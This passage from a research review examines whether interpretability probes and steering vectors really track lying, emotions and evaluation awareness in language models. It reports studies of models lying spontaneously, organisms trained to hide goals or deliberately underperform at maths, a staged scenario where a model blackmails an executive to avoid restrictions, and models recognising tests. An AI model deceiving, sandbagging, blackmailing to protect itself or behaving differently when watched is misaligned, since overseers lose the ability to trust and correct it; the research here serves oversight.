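A probe that depends on the cue instead of the truth will score below 0.5. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.5 on the compliance test, and the exception ranked answers backwards on other tests. The probe trained on true and deceptive replies to the same prompt ranked the false answer above the true one 97% of the time. These probes may be reliable when honesty and obedience go together, which isn't the case when an AI lies because someone told it to.

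Compliance doesn't fully explain the failures with the characters, though. In the table, a probe's compliance score barely predicts its score with a shared character prompt. Two of the probes with very low compliance scores, 0.032 and 0.105, scored 0.901 and 0.885 with a shared character prompt, the highest among the earlier probes. Following a bracket rule and staying in character may be different kinds of compliance, or some other cue may be responsible. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three tests for cues but scored only 0.171 with a shared character prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that further cues probably remain.

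Their own probe is trained on simple true and false statements, plus questions where the system prompt instructs the model to give the wrong answer. The true answer to those questions is both disobedient and unlikely, so the probe can't use obedience or likelihood as a substitute for truth. After this training, its perfect scores on the cue tests are unsurprising. Its score of 0.976 on characters is better evidence because the training data contained no characters, and the probe scored at least 0.900 in all three models. This supports transfer, the second of the five claims. Nobody steered with any of these directions, so the experiment provides no evidence about the other three.

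### Lies that nobody asked for

A prompt to play a flat-earther all but invites false statements. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, compared instructed lies with ones the model produced on its own. They used a probe to pick out training responses that a more careful reviewer should check. In the test scenarios, the system prompt contained an awkward fact, such as a security breach, and a user asked a question that touched on it. Most of the deceptive responses followed an added instruction to deceive, but a few came without one.

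The probe's overall AUROC was 0.94 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.98 for a 70-billion-parameter one. For each kind of lie, the researchers measured how often a deceptive response scored above the truthful response from the same scenario. The rate was between 0.90 and 1.00 for instructed lies and between 0.53 and 0.72 for spontaneous ones. At the threshold the researchers used, the probe flagged 9% of the smaller model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the larger one's.

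The overall score could hide this because spontaneous lies were so rare: 122 of 2,928 deceptive responses from the larger model, or about 4%. Suppose a probe were perfect on instructed lies and no better than a coin toss on spontaneous ones. Its overall AUROC would still be

$$0.958\times 1 + 0.042\times 0.5 \approx 0.98$$

The spontaneous lies were also harder to recognise as lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues describe omissions, euphemisms and selective framing. In one example, a logistics AI told a religious leader that its deliveries had been highly effective, then disclosed that disguised explosives had passed through its checkpoint. The wording was nearly the same as in the truthful version, and the probe scored the two responses within 0.01 of each other, which seems right. They therefore don't take the result as strong evidence that the probe is broken. But a high score on instructed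 lies is little evidence of how well the probe detects subtle spontaneous ones.

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, found much better transfer in Llama-3.1-70B. Here the spontaneous scenarios gave the model an incentive to deceive but did not instruct it to, and another model judged which responses were deceptive. A probe trained on spontaneous lies had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on deceptive and honest examples) of 0.980 on instructed ones. The best probe trained on instructed lies reached 0.893 on spontaneous ones, compared with 0.934 for a probe trained on spontaneous lies. Probes meant to distinguish fabrication from omission did much worse. One trained on instructed lies identified 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions.

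In this study, the honest and deceptive responses could come from different scenarios, so a probe might have learned which situations lead the model to lie. But a probe at the last token of the prompt, after the whole scenario and before any of the response, had a balanced accuracy of only 0.530 on spontaneous lies, so the scenario alone doesn't explain the success of probes on the responses. A more likely reason for the disagreement with Hollinsworth and colleagues is that Luikham kept only responses the judge could label, which would tend to leave out borderline cases.

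Luikham also compared the directions. On response tokens, the instructed and spontaneous directions had a cosine similarity of 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, so roughly a fifth to a quarter of one direction's squared length lies along the other. But the best directions for steering came from the last prompt token, where the probe for spontaneous lies had hardly worked. This table gives the judge's average deception scores out of 100.

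| Prompts and type of lie | Unsteered | Instructed direction subtracted | Instructed direction added | Spontaneous direction subtracted | Spontaneous direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous, fabrication | 6.2 | 1.3 | 84.8 | 3.6 | 45.9 |
| Spontaneous, omission | 49.7 | 17.4 | 75.5 | 14.0 | 87.8 |
| Instructed, fabrication | 92.8 if told to lie, 0.0 if told to be honest | 6.9 | 78.3 | 37.8 | 22.4 |
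| Instructed, omission | 80.2 if told to lie, 1.1 if told to be honest | 14.3 | 82.1 | 40.2 | 80.9 |

(In the instructed rows, Luikham subtracted the directions on prompts that told the model to lie and added them on prompts that told it to be honest.)

The instructed directions usually steered better, even on prompts without an instruction. The exception was omission on spontaneous prompts, where the spontaneous direction was slightly stronger both ways. Luikham suggests that instructed deception is more explicit in the activations. Alternatively, the direction at the end of the prompt may mostly represent "the prompt asks for a lie". Adding it would then work like adding the instruction, and the model would deceive even if the direction had nothing to do with its spontaneous lies.

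Subtraction is a better test of that possibility, because a spontaneous prompt has no instruction to cancel. Among scenarios where the unsteered model fabricated, subtracting the instructed direction made 97% of the responses honest, and subtracting the spontaneous direction made 86% honest. Subtracting random directions made 35% honest on average. The sample is small, since the first two percentages are consistent with 28 and 25 out of 29 scenarios, and some of the random effect may come from selecting scenarios that already had high scores. The difference is still large. The study shows transfer and changed behaviour, with some evidence that the effect is specific. It didn't remove the direction from the model's activations to see whether spontaneous lying depends on it.

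### Models trained to keep a secret

Researchers can also train a model to lie without being instructed to. They call such a model a model organism, by analogy with laboratory animals. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 of them. One kind believes that the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. It uses the feminine verb form when it translates "I went to the bakery" into French, which is evidence that it holds the belief even when it isn't asked about gender.

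This check matters because training a model to say something false doesn't guarantee that it believes otherwise. A model trained to call the sky green may believe it or may have only learned to say it. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of earlier model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. If the labels are wrong, a probe's performance on them is weak evidence of whether it works.

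On their own model organisms, the probe based on honest and dishonest prompts fell from a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52, and their "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Both still had an AUROC of 0.75, so part of the loss came from a threshold that no longer suited the scores. When a system prompt told the model to hide the user's gender, without fine-tuning, the first probe still did poorly, so it probably can't detect this type of lie. But the "Did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that the fine-tuning caused its decline.

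Newer probes do better on many of the same organisms. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 kinds of source. Half of the transcripts contain a falsehood, usually one that contradicts something earlier in the text. They then asked eight model organisms whether they had particular hidden goals. A denial was a lie if the organism had the goal and honest if it didn't, so the same sentence could be either. On five of the eight organisms, the AUROC for telling lies from honest denials was between 0.904 and 0.997.

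Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried a baseline with no probe, in which they asked the model "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared its probabilities of admitting and denying a lie. The median AUROC was 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. On these organisms, the probe provided about as much information as the model's own answer probabilities, so its performance may not be due to the more varied training data.

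One model organism, which deliberately underperforms at maths, shows why the labels remain a problem. The probe's AUROC on its denials was only 0.63, but rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the model may not believe it has the goal until it sees the example, in which case the probe was right. They offer other evidence for this, but the argument is awkward because one could defend any failed lie detector by saying that the model wasn't lying. Cooney and colleagues describe the problem as circular, since you need a way to detect lies before you can prove that a model believes the opposite of what it says.

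The same probes also worked on falsehoods that no experimenter had staged. Models developed in China often repeat official positions on politically sensitive questions, and the probes separated false answers from truthful ones with AUROCs of at least 0.98 in all but the smallest model. But the test used only answers that a judge rated as clearly deceptive or fully truthful, so it provides little evidence about the half-truths on which the earlier detector failed. These results are evidence of transfer, but the most flexible probe is a small neural network that reads many layers and tokens, so its success doesn't mean that a single vector for lying exists.

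### One probe or several

If lies differ this much, a separate probe for each kind may work better. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes, varying the instructions, statements, layers and tokens, and measured how much each choice affected the AUROC. In Gemma 2 9B, the choice of instruction explained 70.6% of the variation, while the choice of factual statements explained 2.5%. They take this as a sign that the probes detect intent rather than the content of the statements. But the instruction is the only thing that differs between the two classes, so its wording would matter most under almost any explanation.

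They then wrote pairs of instructions for particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and tested the probes on ten datasets. The average AUROC was 0.689 with the standard instructions, 0.721 with the best all-round probe (chosen on held-out data), and 0.797 with the best specialised probe chosen separately for each dataset. The biggest gain was on a dataset of lies told under pressure, where instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697.

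The 0.797 overestimates what a user would get, because Natarajan and colleagues picked each winning probe by its score on the test data. They call the figure a ceiling. With 23 candidates, one will usually beat the standard probe by luck alone. However, they also report that on synthetic data, specialised probes often beat the standard one when the type of deception was known in advance. That result and the match between the winning instructions and the type of lie are some evidence against pure luck.

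The case for specialised probes is strongest when someone knows what kind of deception to expect. A probe for lying under pressure may be a good monitor for a sales assistant, but it should be labelled as a probe for "lying under pressure", since the evidence for transfer doesn't extend beyond that. *Telling FIBS* suggests that one detector can cover many kinds of lie if its training data covers them, though Cooney and colleagues found that a more varied set of instructions did not improve the median accuracy of a single linear probe.

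### Emotion vectors from written stories

Stories are another kind of staged example. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, spread over 100 topics. For each emotion, they averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and subtracted the average over all the emotions. Because every emotion had the same topics, differences in topic should mostly cancel.

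To remove further artifacts, Sofroniew and colleagues collected activations on emotionally neutral text, found the directions that accounted for half of the variation in those activations, and removed them from the emotion vectors. This removes features that vary a lot in neutral text, but not features that vary only in emotional stories. They say some dataset confounds probably remain.

The instructions for the stories also banned the name of the emotion and its direct synonyms, so that the vectors wouldn't simply encode those words. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested how much this ban achieves. He took stories that another model had written from the same instructions for 12 emotions, and used the average of fixed word vectors in place of the language model's activations. These averages ignore word order and context, yet they separated each emotion from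 the other eleven with an average AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88 on new topics. Vectors for the emotions' names, without any stories, reached 0.75 to 0.80. A story about grief that never uses the word "grief" still contains words that often occur near it in other text.

This also weakens an argument in *Do LLMs “Feel”?*. The paper used input texts without emotion words and attributed any remaining differences in activations to the model's emotion mechanism, but those texts still had emotional content.

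Sofroniew and colleagues ran some tests that an average of word vectors could not pass. In one, a user says they took Tylenol and are free of pain, and only the dose changes, from 1,000 mg to a life-threatening 8,000 mg. In later layers, activation along the "terrified" vector was higher for the dangerous dose. Changing one digit barely changes the vocabulary, so the model must have combined the dose with its context. This is much better evidence of transfer than accuracy on new stories.

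The vectors mostly reflected the emotion relevant to the current or upcoming words, whoever was speaking, so a high reading for "desperate" still doesn't necessarily mean the assistant is in a desperate state. In a test scenario where the model can blackmail an executive to avoid restrictions, activation along the "desperate" vector jumped when the executive begged a colleague to keep an affair secret. It was also high later, when the model reasoned about blackmail. A monitor based only on high readings would flag both passages.

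Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a vector that tracks a character's emotion even when the character is hiding it or discussing something else. They trained a classifier on staged dialogues of this kind, and it identified the right emotion out of 15 in 39% to 83% of held-out cases, depending on the type of dialogue. But when they searched a large collection of ordinary documents for the passages it scored highest, most had little discernible emotion. They concluded that, despite its good held-out accuracy, the classifier had probably learned quirks of the staged dialogues.

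The steering results concern the assistant's behaviour more directly. The researchers asked the model to choose between pairs of 64 activities and computed an Elo rating for each activity. Adding the "blissful" vector on the words describing an activity raised its rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been chosen half the time would then be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 emotion vectors, the effect of steering correlated at 0.85 with how well the vector's activation had predicted the model's choices before steering. This is some evidence of specificity, because vectors made by the same method had different effects in a predictable order.

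In the blackmail scenario, adding "desperate" or subtracting "calm" made blackmail more common, while subtracting "desperate" or adding "calm" made it less common. In one version, the unsteered model resorted to blackmail 22% of the time. The largest subtraction of "calm" often led the model to email the whole company about the affair, which was at least as bad but wasn't counted as blackmail. The scenario is staged, and the researchers had to use an earlier version of the model because the final one recognised the test too often. But nobody told the model to blackmail anyone or act desperate, so a vector made from stories changed a decision that the prompt hadn't dictated. The study therefore supports the third claim and partly supports the fourth. The evidence that the model itself uses these directions is weaker. The vectors' activations correlate with its choices, and subtracting "desperate"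 reduces blackmail, but subtracting a fixed amount isn't the same as removing the direction.

### The same emotions from text and from pictures

If an emotion vector encodes more than the vocabulary of stories, it should be at least partly similar to a vector for the same emotion built from pictures. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) built vectors for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise in three models that accept both text and images. They used three sets of stories, two sets of photographs of faces, and two sets of generated images.

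Within a model, the text and image vectors for the same emotion had a cosine similarity of only 0.15 to 0.31. At most a tenth of one vector's squared length lies along the other, so most of each vector is specific to its source or to noise. The relations among the six emotions were more similar across text and images. Xing and colleagues found the rotation that best matched the text vectors to the image vectors for five emotions, then applied it to the sixth. For three of the four image sources, the rotated text vector for the sixth emotion had a cosine similarity of 0.29 to 0.53 with its image vector, well above the values for mismatched emotions. For the fourth, a set of face photographs called RAF-DB, only four of nine comparisons passed.

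In RAF-DB, disgust was also closer to happiness, and fear closer to anger, than in most other sources. In general, changing the dataset altered the relations among the emotions more than changing the model did. We would expect this if each vector encodes a good deal about its dataset, and it's a reason to build a vector from several sources before naming it.

Image-derived and text-derived vectors had more similar steering effects than their cosine similarities would predict. In Qwen3-VL, adding an image-derived vector while the model processed a photograph of a face raised the log-probability of the matching emotion by 4.96 and lowered that of the other five by 1.43 on average. Text-derived vectors had similar effects in all three models, while random vectors of the same length had almost none. If only the shared part of the vectors mattered and the effect grew in proportion to it, the text-derived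 vectors should have had less than a third of the effect of the image-derived ones. Either the effect levels off at this steering strength, or the two vectors produce their effects partly through different directions.

Steering changed the model's answer about emotion on 47% of the photographs tested and its answer about gender on 2%, so the effect was fairly specific to emotion. Xing and colleagues also removed the part of the activations along the six vectors, which impaired emotion recognition much more than removing an equally large random part. This supports the fifth claim, that the model uses these directions even without steering, at least for recognising emotions in pictures.

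The raw cosines between emotion vectors from different models are near zero because the models' coordinates differ. Xing and colleagues therefore learned a mapping between models from their activations on ordinary ImageNet photographs, without using the emotion vectors or their labels. After this mapping, the vectors for the same emotion in Ministral-3 and Qwen3-VL had cosines of 0.40 to 0.55, and the mapped vectors could steer the model they were mapped to. They also combined the vectors from all three models into a shared set, which steered two sizes of Gemma 3 that hadn't contributed to it.

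The shared part of these vectors is therefore unlikely to come from a coincidence in one model's training. It could still come from a bias common to all the models' training data, such as a stereotype about what angry faces look like. The experiments also tested how models read other people's faces, so they don't show whether the same vectors affect a model's own conduct, as in the blackmail scenario.

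## Varying the prompt while holding the concept fixed: evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Researchers want to measure it because a model that recognises a safety test could behave better during the test than after release. The easiest measure is how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it might be in a test, but a model can notice this without mentioning it. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite results from the UK AI Security Institute that show this gap. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 raised the subject unprompted 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

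Probes might detect that a model recognizes an evaluation even when it doesn't say so, but the usual data makes them hard to validate. The evaluation prompts come from benchmarks with fixed formats, such as four lettered options, while the deployment prompts come from real chats, so a probe could separate the two by format alone. Testing the probe on another benchmark with the same format doesn't rule this out. A factorial design helps because it combines every version of one feature with every version of another, so each can vary while the other stays fixed.

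### The standard probe and its test set

Most of this work builds on *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025). Nguyen et al. built their best-known probe like a CAA vector, from about 200 questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM eval process?", each with "Yes" and "No" as lettered options. They used it to score 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half from tests and half from real use.

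In Llama-3.3-70B, this probe had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.517 for a random direction, 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the probe wasn't just exploiting spurious cues, but length and special characters are only two of the possible cues. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) trained a classifier on word counts from the same 400 prompts, and it had an AUROC of 0.993 on held-out ones. The evaluation prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions with words like "choices", while the deployment prompts are user requests with words like "write" and "me". A good score on this test set is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects anything more abstract than word choice. Nguyen and colleagues' probe also mistook some user requests for tests when the requests resembled benchmark maths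 problems.

### Crossing context with format

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separated the two features with a 2×2 design. The deployment prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of users' chatbot conversations, and a language model rewrote some of them as benchmark questions. The casual evaluation prompts were the opening lines of dialogues in MuTual, a reasoning benchmark.

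Benchmark questions were also longer than users' messages, with a median of 248 characters against 113. Devbunova sorted the benchmark questions into 30 length ranges and drew the same number of ShareGPT messages from each range, producing two sets of 1,076 prompts with closely matched lengths. Devbunova trained the standard probe on these two sets. The decorrelated probe was trained on all four groups, so format no longer predicted the label. For Llama-3.1-8B, the table gives the percentage of prompts each probe classified as evaluation.

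| Prompts | Source | Standard probe | Decorrelated probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, benchmark format | MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Evaluation, casual format | MuTual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Deployment, casual format | ShareGPT | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Deployment, benchmark format | ShareGPT, rewritten | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The 94.5% is strong evidence that the standard probe responds to format. Tone doesn't explain it, because the probe classified almost none of the users' messages as evaluation when they were rewritten in formal academic language with the same structure. Devbunova also found that some rewrites accidentally included answers. Removing these raised the false alarm rate from 55–70% to about 94%.

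The 0% on casual evaluation prompts is less informative because the opening line of a dialogue usually contains no problem to solve, so a model could hardly recognise it as part of a test. The labels for the rewritten requests are also questionable, since they are based on a prompt's source rather than on whether the model classifies it as a test. A bare question with four options does look like a test, so a probe that perfectly tracked how the model classifies prompts might flag most of these requests too.

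The decorrelated probe gave only 7.2% false alarms, and Devbunova concludes that it learned the context. But it could have learned the source instead, because every deployment prompt came from ShareGPT and no evaluation prompt did. A user's request keeps its subject when it is rewritten as a multiple-choice question, and people ask chatbots about different things than exam writers do, so the subject could identify the source. Testing the probe didn't rule this out, because the test prompts were a random fifth of the same data and had the same sources. The probe could also have used length, since the MuTual lines were shorter than the rest and Devbunova didn't match the lengths.

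Devbunova's results on other benchmarks give some reason to doubt that the probes detect evaluation context. Neither probe flagged any of the 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests for testing models' safety. These are evaluation prompts in free-form text, so a probe for evaluation context should flag some of them, unless this small model doesn't recognise them as tests. Leaving one source out of training would be more informative. If a probe trained without MuTual still flagged its lines, or correctly classified deployment prompts from another chat collection, the source would be a much less likely explanation.

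### Thirty-six wrappers around the same text

Noël used the same tasks in both conditions and changed only the wrapper, the framing text around the task, so the source could not act as a cue. He wrote six evaluation framings, including a monitored trial, a leaderboard and a certification, and six deployment framings, including a private chat and a job that an agent is halfway through. For each of the 36 possible pairs of an evaluation and a deployment framing, he subtracted the average activation under the deployment framing from the average under the evaluation framing.

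Directions computed from the same wrapper pair on two separate halves of the tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different wrapper pairs averaged 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. The first figure is so high because identical task text cancels in the subtraction and the wrapper's wording is the same every time, which leaves very little to vary. Even a single task gave a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.9925 to the one from the full set. Agreement between halves of the tasks is therefore not evidence that the direction is stable across wrappers.

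Noël estimates that 27% of the variance in the directions is common to all the wrappers, 40% is specific to the evaluation framing and 32% to the deployment framing. These shares imply that two directions that share neither framing have a cosine of about 0.27. The average of 0.37 is higher because it includes pairs that share one framing. The common part may well encode evaluation, but most of each direction reflects other differences between the framings, such as being watched or being in the middle of a job.

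Noël usually averaged the activations over all the tokens in the prompt, including the wrapper, but the results didn't depend much on including the wrapper's words. With only the last token, the cosine between wrappers was 0.35 and the cosine within a wrapper was still 0.98.

### A trend that changes direction

The wrapper also affected the conclusion about larger models. For each of four Qwen2.5 models, Noël computed the usual score in this literature, which is the furthest that a direction's AUROC gets from 0.5 at any layer:

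$$S=\max_{\ell}\,\lvert \text{AUROC}_\ell-0.5\rvert$$

He then correlated the score with the logarithm of the model's size. The following three wrappers all used the monitored trial as the evaluation framing:

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent halfway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Service handling an app's requests | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
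| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher could report that evaluation awareness rises with size, falls with size or has no relation to it, depending on the wrapper they used. Across all 36 wrappers, the correlation ranged from −0.99 to +0.94. It was positive for 21 wrappers and negative for 15.

This range is weak evidence that the wrappers differ, because random scores from only four models would make every correlation between −1 and +1 equally likely. The −0.82 in the table comes almost entirely from the smallest model, since the other three have nearly the same score. Noël gives better evidence by showing that each wrapper's trend was repeatable. When he split the test prompts in half and calculated the 36 slopes on each half, the two sets of slopes had a correlation of 0.87, after the standard correction for using half the data. So the wrappers produce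 different trends in these four models, although the trends might not continue in a fifth.

Noël repeated the experiment on six sizes of Qwen3 and four sizes of OLMo-2. In both families, the correlation was again positive for some wrappers and negative for others. It was positive for most wrappers (67% in Qwen3 and 83% in OLMo-2), so a researcher who picked one at random would more often find that larger models scored higher.

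### How many prompts a comparison needs

Noël used generalizability theory to work out how much of the score is due to the model. Psychologists developed the theory to find out how much a person's test result depends on influences, called facets, such as the examiner and the questions. Here the facets are the wrappers and the test prompts, which he divided into four blocks.

The analysis begins by writing each score as a sum. For model $m$, wrapper $w$ and block of test prompts $i$,

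$$X_{mwi}=\mu+a_m+b_w+c_i+(ab)_{mw}+(ac)_{mi}+(bc)_{wi}+e_{mwi}$$

The term $\mu$ is the overall average, and $a_m$ is how far model $m$ tends to score above or below it across prompts. The term $b_w$ is how much wrapper $w$ raises or lowers every model's score equally, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The interaction $(ab)_{mw}$ can change the ranking because it raises some models' scores and lowers others'. The other terms describe the same kinds of effects for the test prompts, and $e_{mwi}$ is the residual.

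Every model is tested with every wrapper and every block of test prompts, so we can estimate how much variance each term contributes. In the four Qwen2.5 models, the model term accounted for 0.8% of the total variance. The interaction between models and wrappers was 13.4 times as large as the interaction between models and test prompts.

These variances then predict how reliable a ranking would be if someone averaged over $k$ wrappers and $n$ blocks of test prompts:

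$$R=\frac{V_m}{V_m+\dfrac{V_{mw}}{k}+\dfrac{V_{mi}}{n}+\dfrac{V_e}{kn}}$$

Here $V_m$ is the variance between models, $V_{mw}$ and $V_{mi}$ are the variances of the models' interactions with wrappers and with test prompts, and $V_e$ is the residual variance. A value of 1 means the differences between models are entirely reliable, and researchers conventionally aim for 0.80. With one wrapper and one block, the value was 0.018. Unlimited test prompts would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited wrappers would raise it to 0.541.

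If the variance between models is set to 1, Noël's figures imply that the model–wrapper interaction is about 45 and the model–prompt interaction is about 3. Adding test prompts shrinks the 3 and the residual in the formula's denominator, but not the 45, which shrinks when wrappers are added.

The measure did not give the four models similar scores under every wrapper, as a good measure would if the models were equally aware of being tested. Equal awareness alone therefore doesn't explain the small model share. Noël also ranked the four models under each wrapper and measured the agreement between the rankings on a scale from 0 to 1. The agreement was 0.066, compared with a typical 0.740 in simulations where the models really differed.

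The number of wrappers needed depends on how much the models differ. With the variance Noël measured in Qwen2.5, no number of wrappers would reach 0.80 without more test prompts. If the models differed as much as published scores suggest, about nine wrappers would be enough. Treating the evaluation and deployment framings as separate facets raises the requirement to 56 evaluation framings. In OLMo-2, where the measured differences between models were larger, ten wrappers were needed.

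These estimates are rough because they come from so few models. The model's share was 3.2% in Qwen3 and 13.1% in OLMo-2, so the 0.8% is the lowest of the three. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) ran a similar analysis of safety benchmarks with five models and got a coefficient of 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. Still, in all three of Noël's model families, the model–wrapper interaction was larger than both the model's own share and the model–prompt interaction.

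Analysis code, like wording, can involve undocumented choices. Noël wrote 12 versions of the analysis code that all fit a published description but differed in details such as which layers and tokens to include. The choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other term. At one point, a change in the invisible line-ending characters reversed the sign of a main result.

### What a direction without the concept scores

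A direction's AUROC has to be compared with what a meaningless direction would get, and 0.5 is too low a baseline. The usual score is the best AUROC from dozens of layers, with 0.3 counted as 0.7, so even a random direction should score above 0.5. Nguyen and colleagues' random direction scored only 0.517, but they tested it at the one layer already chosen for the real probe.

Noël built a content-free direction by keeping the method and data but randomising the labels. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the activations on the two answers to question $i$, the direction is

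$$d(s)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i\,(a_i-b_i)$$

where each $s_i$ is randomly +1 or −1. He repeated this 200 times and treated the average score as a floor. He did this with the questions and published scores from Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, who had applied Nguyen and colleagues' probe to 11 models. Manek's released code contained two ways of formatting the prompts, with no record of which had produced the results, so Noël tried both.

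Across four Qwen2.5 models and both formats, the content-free directions reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores. For the 7B model, the published score was 0.190 and the content-free floors were 0.220 and 0.203. One model scored at least two standard deviations above its floor in one format, and two other models did so in the other format, so no model met that threshold in both.

To see why a meaningless direction does so well, let $\delta$ be the difference between the average activations of the two classes of test prompts, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance of the activations within a class. Along a random direction in $d$ dimensions, the squared gap between the classes averages $\lVert\delta\rVert^2/d$ and the variance within a class averages $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)/d$. The number of dimensions cancels, which leaves

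$$d'^2\approx\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)},\qquad \text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

where $d'$ is the gap in standard deviations and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If multiple-choice questions and user requests differ in enough ways, $\delta$ is large and almost any direction separates them slightly. The formula predicts an average AUROC of 0.570 at a single layer, and Noël observed 0.599. Taking the best layer raises it further.

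Noël found the same problem with refusal directions, where word counts could also separate the harmful instructions from the harmless ones, with an AUROC of 0.993. Across both concepts, only 3 of 11 results were two standard deviations above the floor. A result below the floor provides no evidence that the model can recognise a test, but it doesn't show that the model can't.

### Two published trends

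Noël's criticism partly addressed a disagreement over how evaluation awareness changes with model size. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, tested 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters and reported that evaluation awareness increases with size according to a power law. Manek found no such law. In Gemma 2, the best AUROC fell from 0.756 in the smallest model to 0.586 in the largest. In Qwen2.5, it rose, fell and then partly recovered as model size increased.

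The upward trend remained after the one correction Noël could make. He subtracted the score a model would get just from having many layers to choose from, and the correlation with size fell only from 0.600 to 0.561. He couldn't test content-free directions on these models, so the trend could still have another cause. Chaudhary and colleagues had also left out the Qwen models, partly because the small ones scored unusually high, which they thought might reflect exposure to test data during training. Under Noël's wrappers, the small Qwen models outscored the large ones exactly half the time, so the original pattern is a weak reason for leaving the family out.

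Manek's main finding was that the layer with the best AUROC moves from late in small models to early in large ones, but this held up less well. When Noël resampled the test prompts, the best layer typically moved across 26% of the model's depth, and in one case across 83%. Many layers had nearly the same AUROC, so small changes in the data changed which one ranked first.

Noël attributes the disagreement about the sign of the trend to the wrapper, since his 36 wrappers produced both signs. But Chaudhary et al. and Manek both used the question set from Nguyen et al., so differences in wording can't explain why their results differ. The two studies used different models, and their code may have differed too. Noël's experiment supports the narrower conclusion that neither trend is secure until someone repeats it with other prompts.

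### Format cues in small models, context in larger ones

The same prompt may also measure different things in models of different sizes. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six models to decide whether a text came from a test or from real use and to explain their reasoning. Another model then sorted the explanations into categories, some of which are combined below: "surface cues" covers formatting and artificial-looking names and data, and "deeper cues" covers reasoning about a prompt's purpose and recognising a benchmark.

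| Model | Surface cues | Deeper cues |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 96.0% | 1.5% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 90.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 94.0% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.5% | 16.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 32.5% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 60.0% | 37.0% |

If this is right, benchmark-style prompts would mostly measure sensitivity to format in a small model and something closer to evaluation awareness in a larger one. That would produce the kind of interaction between model and prompt that Noël found. It would also fit Devbunova's results, which came from an 8-billion-parameter model.

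The evidence is indirect, though, because a model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer, and larger models may just give more sophisticated explanations. Singh and Chaudhary also estimated how much each token contributed to the answers of the two Phi-3 models. The most influential 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the effect in the smaller model and 45% in the larger one. This supports a shift away from a few obvious cues, but it doesn't show that the larger model understands the context. Repeating a design like Devbunova's across model sizes would test the shift directly, but nobody has done this yet. Surface cues were still the majority in the largest models, so probes of those models also need a control for format.

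### Does the probe track what the model recognises?

Even a well-controlled design labels a prompt by its origin or framing, which may not match how the model represents it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared probe scores with what six models wrote. It built the probes from 16 pairs of prompts that told the model it was talking to a real user or to an AI evaluator. At the best layer, every probe separated real chats from benchmark prompts with an AUROC above 0.7. But among individual benchmark prompts, the probe's score hardly predicted whether the model would mention being tested. The rank correlation was at most 0.19, and in four of the six models a random direction did better.

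The comparison with random directions matters more here than the low correlation, because at least 93.9% of every model's responses did not mention a test. With so few positive cases, even a perfect probe would have a rank correlation of only about 0.4. A model may also have recognised the test without mentioning it. Adding the probe's direction still made the tested models mention evaluation more, by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a 0–3 scale, so the direction could change behaviour without predicting it.

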